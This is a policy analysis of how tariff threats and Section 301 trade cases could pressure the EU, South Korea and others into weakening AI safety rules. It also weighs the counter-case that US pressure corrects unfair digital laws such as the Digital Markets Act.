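# How trade disputes and tariff bargaining could trade away AI safety rules

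## Tariffs as leverage and the AI safety rules they could reach

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. Governments use tariffs to raise money, to protect domestic producers, and to press other governments to change their policies, either by threatening a tariff or by offering to lower one. The United States has used this leverage against foreign taxes on its digital companies. In recent years the European Union, South Korea and two US states have passed AI safety rules, which place legal duties on developers or users of AI systems with the aim of preventing serious harm. These duties typically include assessing risks, testing models, reporting incidents and securing systems against theft. Governments could agree to weaken them in order to avoid or reduce tariffs.

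Tariffs are the most visible obstacle to trade, but labeling standards, licensing requirements and compulsory inspections can also make it harder for foreign firms to sell in a market. Trade officials call such laws and practices non-tariff barriers, whatever their purpose. A requirement to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities before selling it may be a sound safety measure and also a non-tariff barrier for the foreign company that bears the cost.

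Trade linkage means making a concession on trade depend on a concession in another field. Washington might, for example, offer a lower tariff on a country's steel if that country postpones an AI law. If a parliament postpones the same law because its own companies complained, there is no linkage, even if tariff talks are under way. The two cases can look alike from outside.

American AI companies sell a great deal abroad, but few European or Korean AI companies sell enough in the United States for retaliation in kind to hurt. European and Korean carmakers and steelmakers do sell enough, so it makes sense for Washington to respond to foreign AI rules by threatening tariffs on their goods. Suppose a country ships $40 billion worth of cars a year to the United States and Washington threatens to raise the tariff from 15% to 25%. If sales held up, the extra duty would be $4 billion a year. The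 carmakers, their unions and the regions where they build would then have a reason to ask their government whether the AI law is worth it.

Carrying out such a threat also costs the United States money, because American importers pay the duty. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which estimated that American businesses and households bore about 90% of the economic burden of the 2025 tariffs. Foreign exporters lose mainly through lower sales, so the threat probably puts the most pressure on them where American buyers can easily switch suppliers.

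### How a Section 301 case runs

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is the main US statute for acting against a foreign law. It lets the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates US trade deals, investigate foreign practices and retaliate against them. USTR can open a case itself, or any interested person, such as a company or trade association, can file a petition, which USTR must accept or reject within 45 days (Congressional Research Service, *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, 2026).

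USTR must then ask the foreign government for consultations. If the dispute concerns a trade agreement and the talks fail, USTR must take it to that agreement's dispute procedure. Meanwhile, an interagency committee collects written comments and holds hearings. In a case opened in March 2026 about excess factory capacity, USTR (2026) requested consultations with 16 economies, took comments until April 15 and scheduled hearings from May 5. If no trade agreement is involved, USTR normally has 12 months to reach a finding.

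USTR must act if it finds that a foreign practice violates a trade agreement, or that the practice is "unjustifiable", meaning contrary to US rights under international law, and burdens US commerce. It may act if it finds that the practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens US commerce. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2024 Edition* (2024) defines an unreasonable practice as one that may break no international obligation but is "otherwise unfair and inequitable". It defines commerce to include services and transfers of information. An AI safety rule could therefore become a target without breaching any treaty, and the definition of "unreasonable" has no exception for safety laws.

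Tariffs are the preferred form of import restriction, but USTR can also suspend trade concessions, charge fees on the foreign country's services or restrict them, and limit the federal licenses that foreign service suppliers need. It may target any goods or economic sector, even if unrelated to the disputed practice, which gives it a legal basis for answering a technology law with a tariff on cars. The statute caps retaliation at the value of the burden on US commerce when action is mandatory, but sets no such cap when action is discretionary, as it would most likely be for a complaint about an AI law.

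USTR has time to bargain before it imposes a remedy. It ordinarily has 30 days to put one into effect, but it may delay by up to 180 days if it sees substantial progress toward a solution. It may also accept a binding agreement in which the other government promises to drop or phase out the practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that breaking this promise counts as violating a trade agreement, which requires USTR to act. If a country gave up an AI safety rule this way, restoring the rule would therefore be riskier than first passing it was.

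A president can also exempt a class of foreign laws from trade action. In May 2000 President Clinton barred discretionary Section 301 action against sub-Saharan African laws that widened access to HIV/AIDS medicines, if they met the international minimum standard for intellectual property protection. Officials could still raise concerns with the governments involved, and the order gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

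### What replaced the emergency tariffs

During 2025 the Trump administration relied on a quicker instrument, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on national emergencies, to impose tariffs without first investigating any foreign practice. The challenged tariffs included a 10% baseline on all trading partners and rates of up to 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The vote was 6–3 (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*).

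The president immediately imposed a 10% global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which limits such tariffs to 150 days. In March USTR opened two Section 301 investigations so that new tariffs could replace it when it expired. One covered excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, and the other covered how 60 economies police imports made with forced labor. Semmel, Braverman and Sprenkel (2026), in *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Into Excess Supply, Forced Labor Prohibitions*, note that Section 301 suited this purpose because it doesn't limit the scope or duration of a remedy, apart from requiring a review every four years. The new forced-labor tariffs came in July, just as the Section 122 tariff expired.

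On November 25, 2026, USTR (2026) found the manufacturing practices of 14 economies, including the EU, unreasonable and a burden on US commerce, and proposed a tariff for each. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the EU's rate as 15%, including the ordinary customs duty. As of early December 2026, written comments are due by January 5, 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026), and hearings open on January 25.

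| Tariff | Legal basis | Rate | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency tariffs of 2025 | IEEPA | 10% baseline, higher for some countries | Struck down in February 2026 |
| Global stopgap | Section 122 | 10% | Expired in July 2026 |
| Forced-labor tariffs, 60 economies | Section 301 | 10% or 12.5%, with exemptions | In force since July 2026 |
| Brazil, digital trade and other practices | Section 301 | 25%, with exemptions | In force since July 2026 |
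| Excess-capacity tariffs, 14 economies | Section 301 | 15% for the EU; other rates vary | Proposed, not in force |

Almazora reports that the new duties would not be added to the forced-labor tariffs for any target except China. The Supreme Court's ruling also did not affect Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the national-security statute behind the US duties on cars and steel. According to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), the administration used it again to impose duties on polysilicon, a solar-panel material, starting December 4.

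The change of statute matters for technology laws because IEEPA tariffs required only a declared emergency, while Section 301 tariffs require USTR to find a foreign "act, policy, or practice" unfair. An administration that wants to keep its tariffs now has to keep finding such practices, and foreign regulation is an obvious place to look. Semmel and colleagues report that, after the ruling, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer named digital services taxes and discrimination against US technology companies among the subjects of possible further cases. None of the six investigations that the second Trump administration had opened by October 2026 has an AI safety rule as its stated subject. The Brazilian case, which covers digital trade and electronic payments along with ethanol, comes closest.

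Governments can still bargain over a law that no trade case targets. The proposed tariff rate for Vietnam is 35%, falling to 20% if it concludes a trade agreement with Washington. India's would fall from 25% to 17% on the same condition. The investigation concerns factories, but the agreement a country signs to get the lower rate can contain terms on anything, including digital rules. The EU's 15% rate matches the ceiling in the Turnberry deal, its July 2025 tariff agreement with the United States, so the EU could lose that ceiling in any later dispute over technology law.

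Section 301 is slower than the emergency powers were, and it gives opponents a written record to challenge. Two small American businesses sued over the forced-labor tariffs the day after the administration announced them, according to The Korea Times' *2 US businesses sue Trump gov't over new Section 301 tariffs* (2026). Small businesses have since argued that the report behind the tariffs does not meet the statute's requirements, according to Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*. Courts have so far deferred heavily to USTR in Section 301 cases, so other governments cannot count on a judge to remove the threat.

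### The AI safety rules in question

The EU AI Act contains the broadest set of duties. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties, and the Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must run evaluations that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

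The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines in August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about recent safety incidents, including their number, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed in response. An open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urges the EU to use its full powers to follow up on such requests, up to fines and removal from the market.

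The AI Act's high-risk duties cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending package known as the AI omnibus postponed them. One of them requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before deployment. It now applies from December 2, 2027, and the Commission is still consulting on the template for the assessment.

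South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it adds duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life and set up a system for handling incidents. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines during a grace period of at least a year.

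California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

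Section 301 covers only foreign practices, so USTR cannot use it against California or New York, but the two state laws still matter to the bargaining. An American negotiator who called the EU's incident reporting rules an unfair burden would be objecting to something California already requires of the same companies. The objection would be stronger against duties with no American counterpart, such as much of the AI Act's high-risk regime.

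### How a rule can weaken

Dilution means any weakening of a rule. It takes five forms, of which repeal is the most obvious. The real cases below illustrate these forms but do not by themselves show that trade pressure caused the dilution.

- Repeal: in January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that had made developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results to the government.
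- Delay: the AI omnibus moved the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027.
- Narrowing: a legislature could raise a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and so release every model in between from its testing duties.
- Weak enforcement: a regulator could receive a poor risk assessment, send a polite letter and never open a case.
- A rule never proposed: a ministry could shelve a draft incident-reporting law because its trade colleagues warn of a tariff.

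Repeal and delay are easy to see because both require a dated, public legal act. Narrowing a rule also changes a written text, but the change may be in a technical annex or an implementing decree, where only someone who compares successive drafts will notice it. Even when the change is clear, its cause may not be, because domestic companies often ask for the same amendment as a foreign government.

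Weak enforcement is much harder to observe than the repeal of a law. A year without fines could mean that companies comply, that the regulator lacks staff, or that someone senior has asked it to wait until a trade deal is signed. Information requests like those the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic help a little, because outsiders can check whether anything follows them. A rule that was never proposed usually leaves no public trace. A count of repealed laws will therefore understate the effect of trade pressure if governments mostly give way early and quietly. It is just as easy to overstate the effect, since most countries without an AI safety law never planned to pass one, and the lack of a law alone is not evidence that a tariff threat stopped it. Distinguishing a law dropped under trade pressure from one that was never planned takes evidence from inside government, such as a leaked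 draft, a legislative timetable that changed during tariff talks, or an official willing to explain why a bill disappeared.

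## The view that AI safety rules will be traded away

People who expect governments to trade away AI safety rules worry less that the rules will be repealed than that they will be quietly weakened. In March 2025, a few months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI applied, current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected to a draft code of practice, the document that tells AI companies how to comply. The first two drafts told developers to consider whether a model could cause large-scale discrimination, according to Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The third draft moved discrimination and risks to democratic processes to a list "for potential consideration", although the Act itself had not changed. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and his co-signatories asked the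 EU's technology commissioner to reject any code that failed to protect society against systemic risks, in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, 2025). Benifei told Fortune that there was pressure from the United States, but that it was naive to think concessions would satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough".

Digital-rights groups say much the same about EU technology law as a whole. In September 2025, two weeks after the EU and the United States published the Turnberry joint statement, more than 40 organizations wrote to the Commission's president that European compromises "have only encouraged the US administration to push for more". Their letter, AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* (2025), names the AI Act among the laws at risk. In EPIC's *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations*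 (2026), ten American organizations predict that Washington will keep pushing until the EU removes its digital protections or makes them useless, but they admit that they cannot know why the Commission chose to simplify its laws.

In Britain, the fear concerns an AI safety bill that ministers never introduced. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK parliament's technology committee, warned in March 2025 that the government might be delaying the bill to align itself with the Trump administration, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). Meyers (2025) writes in *The EU must keep digital policy off the table*, an analysis for the Centre for European Reform, that the bill would have made companies hand over their large models for government testing. By July, Meyers adds, ministers were promising "comprehensive" AI legislation, so the delay may have been temporary.

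### How linking two issues makes a deal possible

Trade linkage is a form of issue linkage, the joining of separate subjects in one negotiation. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) distinguished two motives for it. A country that dominates one field may want to extend its bargaining power into another, which they thought explained most of the well-publicized linkage proposals of their time. The other motive is mutual benefit, since countries that value things differently can gain by exchanging them.

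Suppose Washington wants a partner to drop a rule that requires AI testing, and the partner wants a lower tariff on cars. If they negotiate the two issues separately, both talks fail because neither side offers anything in return for what it wants. In joint talks, they can exchange the testing rule for the tariff cut. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) describes this as creating a zone of possible agreement, a set of deals that each side prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can also destroy such a zone, or let the stronger side take more.

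A threat makes the two motives harder to tell apart. If the partner's cars already face a 15% tariff and Washington threatens 25%, the partner has a reason to make concessions just to keep the rate it had before the threat.

Both governments can gain from a linked deal even if some people at home lose. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues that linkage overcomes domestic resistance by giving more groups a stake in the outcome. An earlier version, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001), examined 267 cases from US farm trade negotiations with Japan and the EU between 1970 and 1999. Major liberalization was much more likely when negotiators tied farm and industrial goods into a single package that governments had to accept or reject whole. Manufacturers, who had no particular interest in rice quotas, then had a reason to lobby against them.

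Farmers bore the cost of those deals, and governments often compensated them. Japan passed a spending package for rural areas when it ratified the agreement that opened its rice market. If a government gave up an AI testing requirement to protect its car exports, carmakers would gain and the public would face a somewhat higher risk. It would be hard to say whom to compensate, or by how much.

Davis found that threats alone had inconsistent effects, which gives the pessimists less support. In a 1992 dispute, the EU agreed to reduce oilseed subsidies after the United States threatened prohibitive duties on European wine and wheat products. But the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef even after the United States imposed sanctions. Linkage worked best when an institution, usually a formal trade round, made it credible, and a president's threat on social media has far less institutional backing.

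Tariffs put pressure on other countries by limiting access to one country's market. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes leverage that comes instead from control over the hubs of international networks, such as the one banks use for payment messages. A state with authority over a hub can collect information from it or cut others off, and can use either power to "compel policy change". *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as the ability to turn a position in a network into a bargaining advantage.

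Unlike a car tariff, a threat to withhold advanced AI chips comes close to fitting this definition. Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025 Trump warned countries that regulate American technology companies that they could face both tariffs and restrictions on chips. A country that depends on American chips to run its own AI industry might fear the chip restrictions more. To use its control of a hub this way, a government also needs the right domestic institutions. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could collect information from internet communications but lacked the institutions to order other countries cut off. Export controls give it that authority for chips.

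### When a government concedes

A simple condition captures most of the argument. A government concedes when

p × L > B + R

Here p is the chance that the other country carries out its threat, and L is the loss the tariff would cause. B is the political value of the rule to the government, meaning the loss the government would accept to keep the rule. R is the loss from the further demands that giving way would invite.

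In this invented example, a government thinks there is a 50% chance of a tariff that would cost its economy €10 billion, so the expected loss is €5 billion. It would accept a loss of €4 billion to keep its AI testing law, and it estimates that giving up the law would invite further demands costing €3 billion. The expected loss from the tariff is less than the total of €7 billion, so the government keeps the law.

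| Invented case | p × L | B + R | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Keeps the rule |
| Few voters care about the rule | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Concedes |
| The loss falls on an organized industry | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Concedes |
| Few voters care, but further demands look costly | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Keeps the rule |

In the third case the economic loss is still €10 billion, but the government weighs it as if it were €15 billion because it falls on carmakers with lobbyists and factories in marginal districts. Large European car, luxury-goods and spirits companies did lobby for relief from US tariffs in 2025, according to *Trade and Digital Agreements* (Godement, 2025), written for the French think tank Institut Montaigne.

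With the same numbers, the government at the starting point would concede only if it thought the threatened tariff was more than 70% likely. If few voters cared about the rule, it would concede at any likelihood above 40%.

### Why safety rules look cheap to concede

The pessimists' case depends on B being small for AI safety rules. If a developer skips a round of tests for dangerous capabilities, probably nobody is harmed that day. The public instead faces a higher chance of a serious accident, perhaps years away, and people in other countries share that risk. A carmaker, by contrast, can calculate precisely what a tariff costs it. Davis describes farmers as the classic example of a powerful lobby, and recalls Japanese farmers driving tractors through central Tokyo to protest US demands. Farmers still lost ground in package deals, and the people who benefit from AI testing are far less organized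 than farmers.

The dispute over car safety rules suggests that measurable benefits may not protect a rule from being traded away. More than 75 civil society groups and cities objected that the Turnberry deal implies European acceptance of lower US vehicle standards, according to Global NCAP's *Accepting lower US vehicle safety standards would put lives at risk*. Road deaths are immediate and easy to measure, unlike the harms AI testing is meant to prevent.

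The beef ban is a counterexample. It protected consumers, a large and scattered group, and the EU kept it despite sanctions. The ban also had an organized lobby behind it, because European cattle farmers gained from less competition. Digital rules can have organized support too. Mark Wu of Harvard, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), saw powerful European constituencies that favored regulating platforms and "would be loath to trade this away for lower U.S. tariffs". AI safety rules do not obviously have such powerful supporters, though a serious accident could quickly create them.

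The regulated companies are mostly foreign, and because they are few and large, they can easily organize to ask their own government to oppose the rules. American companies are the leading suppliers of both AI models and AI systems to the EU, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), an article critical of the Act. In March 2025, several US industry groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, asked Trump to "assertively engage foreign governments" to deter AI policies the groups considered harmful, as Agence Europe's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations* reports.

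This makes a threat more likely, but it does not make the rule easier to give up. Voters are less likely to punish a government for costs that fall on foreign companies than for costs at home, which gives the government a reason to keep the rule. The companies also disagree among themselves. In an op-ed summarized in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford noted that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft chose to sign the code of practice while Meta looked to Washington for support.

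The argument is stronger when it concerns enforcement, because opening fewer investigations needs no vote. Repealing an EU law takes a vote in Parliament and the agreement of member governments. Bernd Lange, Parliament's lead negotiator on the US trade deal, insisted in May 2026 that tariff threats could not dictate Parliament's procedures, as Euronews (2026) reported. In April 2026 the Commission confirmed that it planned a "formal dialogue" with Washington on enforcing EU technology laws. EDRi's *Europe's digital laws are not bargaining chips* (2026), a statement by a network of digital-rights groups, warned that the talks could become a back door for weakening those laws.

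The drafting of the code shows how much companies can influence these details. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, found that American companies made up nearly half of the organizations invited to special workshops for model developers. Their findings, summarized in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, also include reports that the US mission to the EU pressed the Commission over the code. The Commission replied that all participants had equal opportunities to contribute.

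Weak enforcement can also result from a lack of money and staff. The same newsletter quotes Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who helped draft the Act, saying that "most member states are almost broke" and are losing experts to technology companies. The Commission also sometimes uses its powers despite pressure. By July 2025, while tariff talks continued, it had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

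The claim that trade ministries bargain without safety expertise has the weakest support. It is inferred mainly from how governments divide their work, not from a documented negotiation in which officials gave away a safety duty by mistake. Members of the European Parliament do seem to see a danger. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements* reports that they want trade agreements to preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act. In the EU, however, the Commission both negotiates trade deals and enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so its trade officials can ask colleagues what a testing duty is for. The greater risk is probably that the Commission's leaders understand the duty and still give it lower priority than car exports.

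### Whether yielding invites new demands

Benifei's remark that concessions "would never be enough" is a claim about R. Godement makes the same claim, arguing that conceding to this administration signals weakness. Concessions might also not be enough because a concession on one rule can become an argument against the next. EPIC and its co-signatories say US officials presented the EU's plan to simplify its digital laws as an admission that the laws stifle innovation.

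Events since the Turnberry deal partly fit this account. Trump issued his August 2025 warning within days of the joint statement. In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified the deal, he threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxes the revenue of American technology companies, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026). In July he announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU over its fines on such companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

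But the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the EU had "stood firm" on its digital rules in the Turnberry deal. If so, the US was repeating a demand that the EU had refused, and the new threats are weak evidence that concessions on digital rules encourage further demands. Canada is a clearer example, because it withdrew its digital services tax and, as Meyers notes, Trump threatened higher tariffs anyway.

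Canada's retreat may have encouraged Trump, which would make R large. Or Trump may have intended to threaten Canada whatever it did, in which case R was small but the concession gave Canada little protection. The basic condition misses the second possibility because it assumes that conceding ends the threat. If conceding only lowers the chance of the tariff from p to q, the government gains (p − q) × L. In the invented example, a fall from 50% to 30% is worth €2 billion, too little to justify giving up even the rule that few voters care about.

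The government should hold out on either reading, so this argument is also a reason to think safety rules might survive. Pessimists can answer that R is delayed and uncertain, much like the benefits of the rule itself. A minister who concedes gets credit for saving jobs this year, and a successor may have to face the next demand.

### Divided governments, bluffs and symbolic concessions

The condition treats a government as one person with one set of values. The EU has 27 governments, and they disagreed in July 2025. France wanted a tougher response, while von der Leyen's team feared an escalating trade war, according to The Irish Times' *How the EU succumbed to Trump's tariff steamroller* (2025). Eastern and northern members also worried about losing American military protection. For them L included much more than tariffs, so a calculation based on exports alone would understate their reasons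 to yield. Division also makes it harder for the EU to raise the cost to Washington of making a threat, since member governments must agree before the EU can use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that permits countermeasures.

In the condition, p is the threatened government's own estimate of the chance that the tariff will be imposed. A president can therefore win a concession by bluffing, and outsiders may never learn that it was a bluff. Repeated empty threats should lower p over time. But a count of tariffs that took effect will miss the threats that worked, because a government that concedes in time never faces the tariff.

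Some apparent concessions are changes a government wanted to make anyway. Meyers argues that Britain presented independent policy decisions as favors to Washington, and that the EU could do the same with the final code of practice. The Commission had softened earlier drafts, in many places to spare European AI companies paperwork. The Future of Life Institute newsletter reported that in 2025 Germany's digital ministry was discussing lighter AI regulation with Brussels, and that Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in the parts of the AI Act that did not yet apply. A government that regards a rule as a burden may weaken it with or without a tariff threat.

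Pressure can also raise B. In November 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked the EU to loosen its digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. Joachim Schild of Trier University classed the demand as geoeconomic coercion, and politicians who see it that way may find it harder to give in. The largest shift in European attitudes came from Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, a dispute unrelated to technology. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) describes it as a turning point for European officials. A politician who had given little thought to AI testing may now defend it because the US government wants it removed.

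## The view that trade pressure corrects unfair digital rules

Supporters of American trade pressure argue that some foreign digital laws are unfair to American companies, and that threatening tariffs is a legitimate way to make governments change them. In July 2026, 25 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to President Trump about the EU's "economic extraction and regulatory coercion against American firms", according to a Reuters report by Foo. MLex's *US lawmakers warn Trump over EU's 'extreme interpretations' of DMA* (2026) reports that they asked him to use "all available tools" and to make clear that the EU's access to the American market "is not guaranteed".

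The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the most detailed argument for this view in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, published in June 2026. Its lead author, Meredith Broadbent, once chaired the US International Trade Commission. The paper cites a letter to President Biden in which Ron Wyden, a Democrat, Mike Crapo, a Republican, and 30 other senators defended fair treatment of American digital companies abroad. So the complaint is older than the current administration and has support in both parties.

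### The case against the Digital Markets Act

ITIF focuses on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to companies the law calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must have annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of €75 billion. It must also run a platform service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. By ITIF's count, five of the seven gatekeepers are American, as are 21 of the 23 services the law covers.

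The other two gatekeepers are ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Booking.com, which is based in Amsterdam but belongs to an American group. Counted by ownership, six of the seven gatekeepers are therefore American. But ByteDance's inclusion contradicts the House members' claim that the EU spares Chinese competitors.

ITIF concedes that the DMA's text is neutral. As evidence that the law was meant to target American companies, it cites Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the DMA. Schwab wanted the law to focus on "the top five" companies and not include a European one just to "appease the U.S." He may have meant only that the five largest companies caused the problem, wherever they came from. The European Commission maintains that its platform laws apply equally to every company in the EU market, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade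 probe into EU tech rules* (2026). As long as American companies lead the market, any law for the largest platforms will mostly cover American companies.

ITIF argues that the DMA should select companies by market power rather than size. Britain's equivalent law requires regulators to show that a company has "substantial and entrenched market power" before they impose duties on it. The DMA goes by size instead, so a European company such as Spotify could dominate its own market and still escape the law. This is a reasonable criticism of the DMA's criteria, whether or not the EU chose them with American companies in mind.

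The complaint about money relies mainly on fines. ITIF reports that the EU fined American technology companies $6.7 billion in 2024, equal to nearly 20% of its tariff revenue. It also counts more than €11 billion in fines on Google across four antitrust cases. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) puts the fines on Google at over 2% of the EU's budget, but doesn't give the years compared. These totals are weak evidence against the DMA. The Commission issued its first DMA fines in April 2025, so none of the 2024 total came from that law. The Google total came from ordinary competition law, which has no size threshold.

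A company can avoid a fine by complying, but compliance is expensive too. ITIF cites industry estimates that it costs each American gatekeeper about $200 million a year. Meta had spent more than 590,000 working hours on compliance by March 2024, roughly what 300 full-time employees work in a year. One study cited by ITIF estimates that the five American companies lose between $8.2 billion and $18.1 billion in revenue a year. It also suggests that slower growth could cost them $500 billion to $800 billion in 2030 alone, but that figure depends on guessing what they would have earned without the law. Some lost revenue is also intended, because a competition law works partly by helping customers move to rivals.

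The third complaint is forced transfer of technology. The Commission has told Apple to let other companies' devices work with its own free of charge, and it has considered making Google share search data with competitors. After the Commission fined Google in July 2026, USTR called the Commission's separate DMA measures on Android and search "a de facto forced technology transfer". The description fits sharing search data better than it fits the Apple requirement. Competitors could use Google's search data to improve their own search engines, but Apple can let a rival's headphones connect to an iPhone without revealing how it built the phone.

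### Discrimination on paper and in effect

A law discriminates de jure if its text treats foreign companies worse, for instance by charging them a higher license fee, and de facto if its text is neutral but the burden falls on foreign companies. ITIF instead follows American constitutional law and counts a neutral text as de jure discrimination if officials intended it to hit a particular group. It cites a 1973 Supreme Court case about Denver, where the school board used a neutral neighborhood-school policy to keep schools segregated.

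In trade law, a regulation's effect on competition matters more than the motive behind it. The main rule here is national treatment, which requires a government to treat foreign suppliers no less favorably than similar domestic ones. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on services, applies this rule in sectors that a government has agreed to open. A government can break the rule even by treating foreign and domestic suppliers identically, if doing so changes the conditions of competition in favor of domestic suppliers.

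A neutral threshold can therefore be unlawful, but the number of foreign companies above it is not enough to decide whether it is. Suppose a law covers platforms with more than 50 million users, and all six platforms of that size are foreign. If a domestic platform with 45 million users competes for the same customers and causes the same harm, the foreign platforms have a good argument that the threshold protects their domestic competitor. Their argument is much weaker if the largest domestic platform has 200,000 users.

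Two WTO disputes about cigarettes show how much the reason for the unequal burden matters. The Dominican Republic required importers and domestic producers to post bonds of the same size. Honduras complained that the bond cost importers more per cigarette because they sold fewer. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the complaint because the difference came from the importer's market share, not from the cigarettes' foreign origin. The second dispute was about an American ban on flavored cigarettes that covered clove cigarettes, mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, mostly from the United States. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled against the ban because it found the American reasons for exempting menthol unpersuasive.

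The EU could compare the DMA to the Dominican bond, since the DMA burdens gatekeepers because of their size. ITIF would find the menthol case closer, with Spotify in the place of menthol. However, both disputes concerned goods. Under the GATS, which covers services, a government justifies an unequal burden mainly through the treaty's exceptions, one of which covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. That exception suits an AI testing requirement far better than a competition law.

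USTR does not have to win this argument before a WTO panel. ITIF notes that discrimination under Section 301 includes denying national treatment, but USTR itself decides whether a practice does so. USTR can also act against a practice it considers merely unreasonable. ITIF acknowledges that European negotiators regard such unilateral action as illegal under WTO rules.

### What ITIF would threaten besides tariffs

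ITIF would prefer a negotiated change to the DMA and treats a Section 301 case as a last resort. It suggests that tariffs might be less effective in a dispute over services, partly because Washington has used them against Europe before. If USTR did choose tariffs, ITIF would aim them at goods that American industry can do without, such as European luxury goods ($11 billion to $12 billion of US imports a year) and beauty products (about $7 billion).

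One alternative is a retaliatory tax. In 2025 Congress considered Section 899, a surcharge of 5% to 20% on dividends, interest, royalties and business profits paid to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes". Congress dropped it after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from parts of the global minimum tax. ITIF takes this as proof that a threat can work without being carried out, and proposes a similar provision aimed at the DMA.

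ITIF also proposes using the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. European companies often buy American technology firms, as Siemens did when it bought the software company Altair for $10 billion. If USTR ruled against the DMA, CFIUS could examine such purchases more closely, including earlier ones that the buyers never reported to it. ITIF expects some resistance within the committee to treating a European competition law as a security threat, and suggests that an executive order or a new law could resolve it.

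These measures would reach companies that have little to do with the disputed law, just as a tariff on cars would. ITIF defends this by noting that European technology companies operate freely in the United States, where it says 11 of them together earn more than $129 billion a year. That total is somewhat too high because the figures for some companies, such as DHL, cover all of the Americas.

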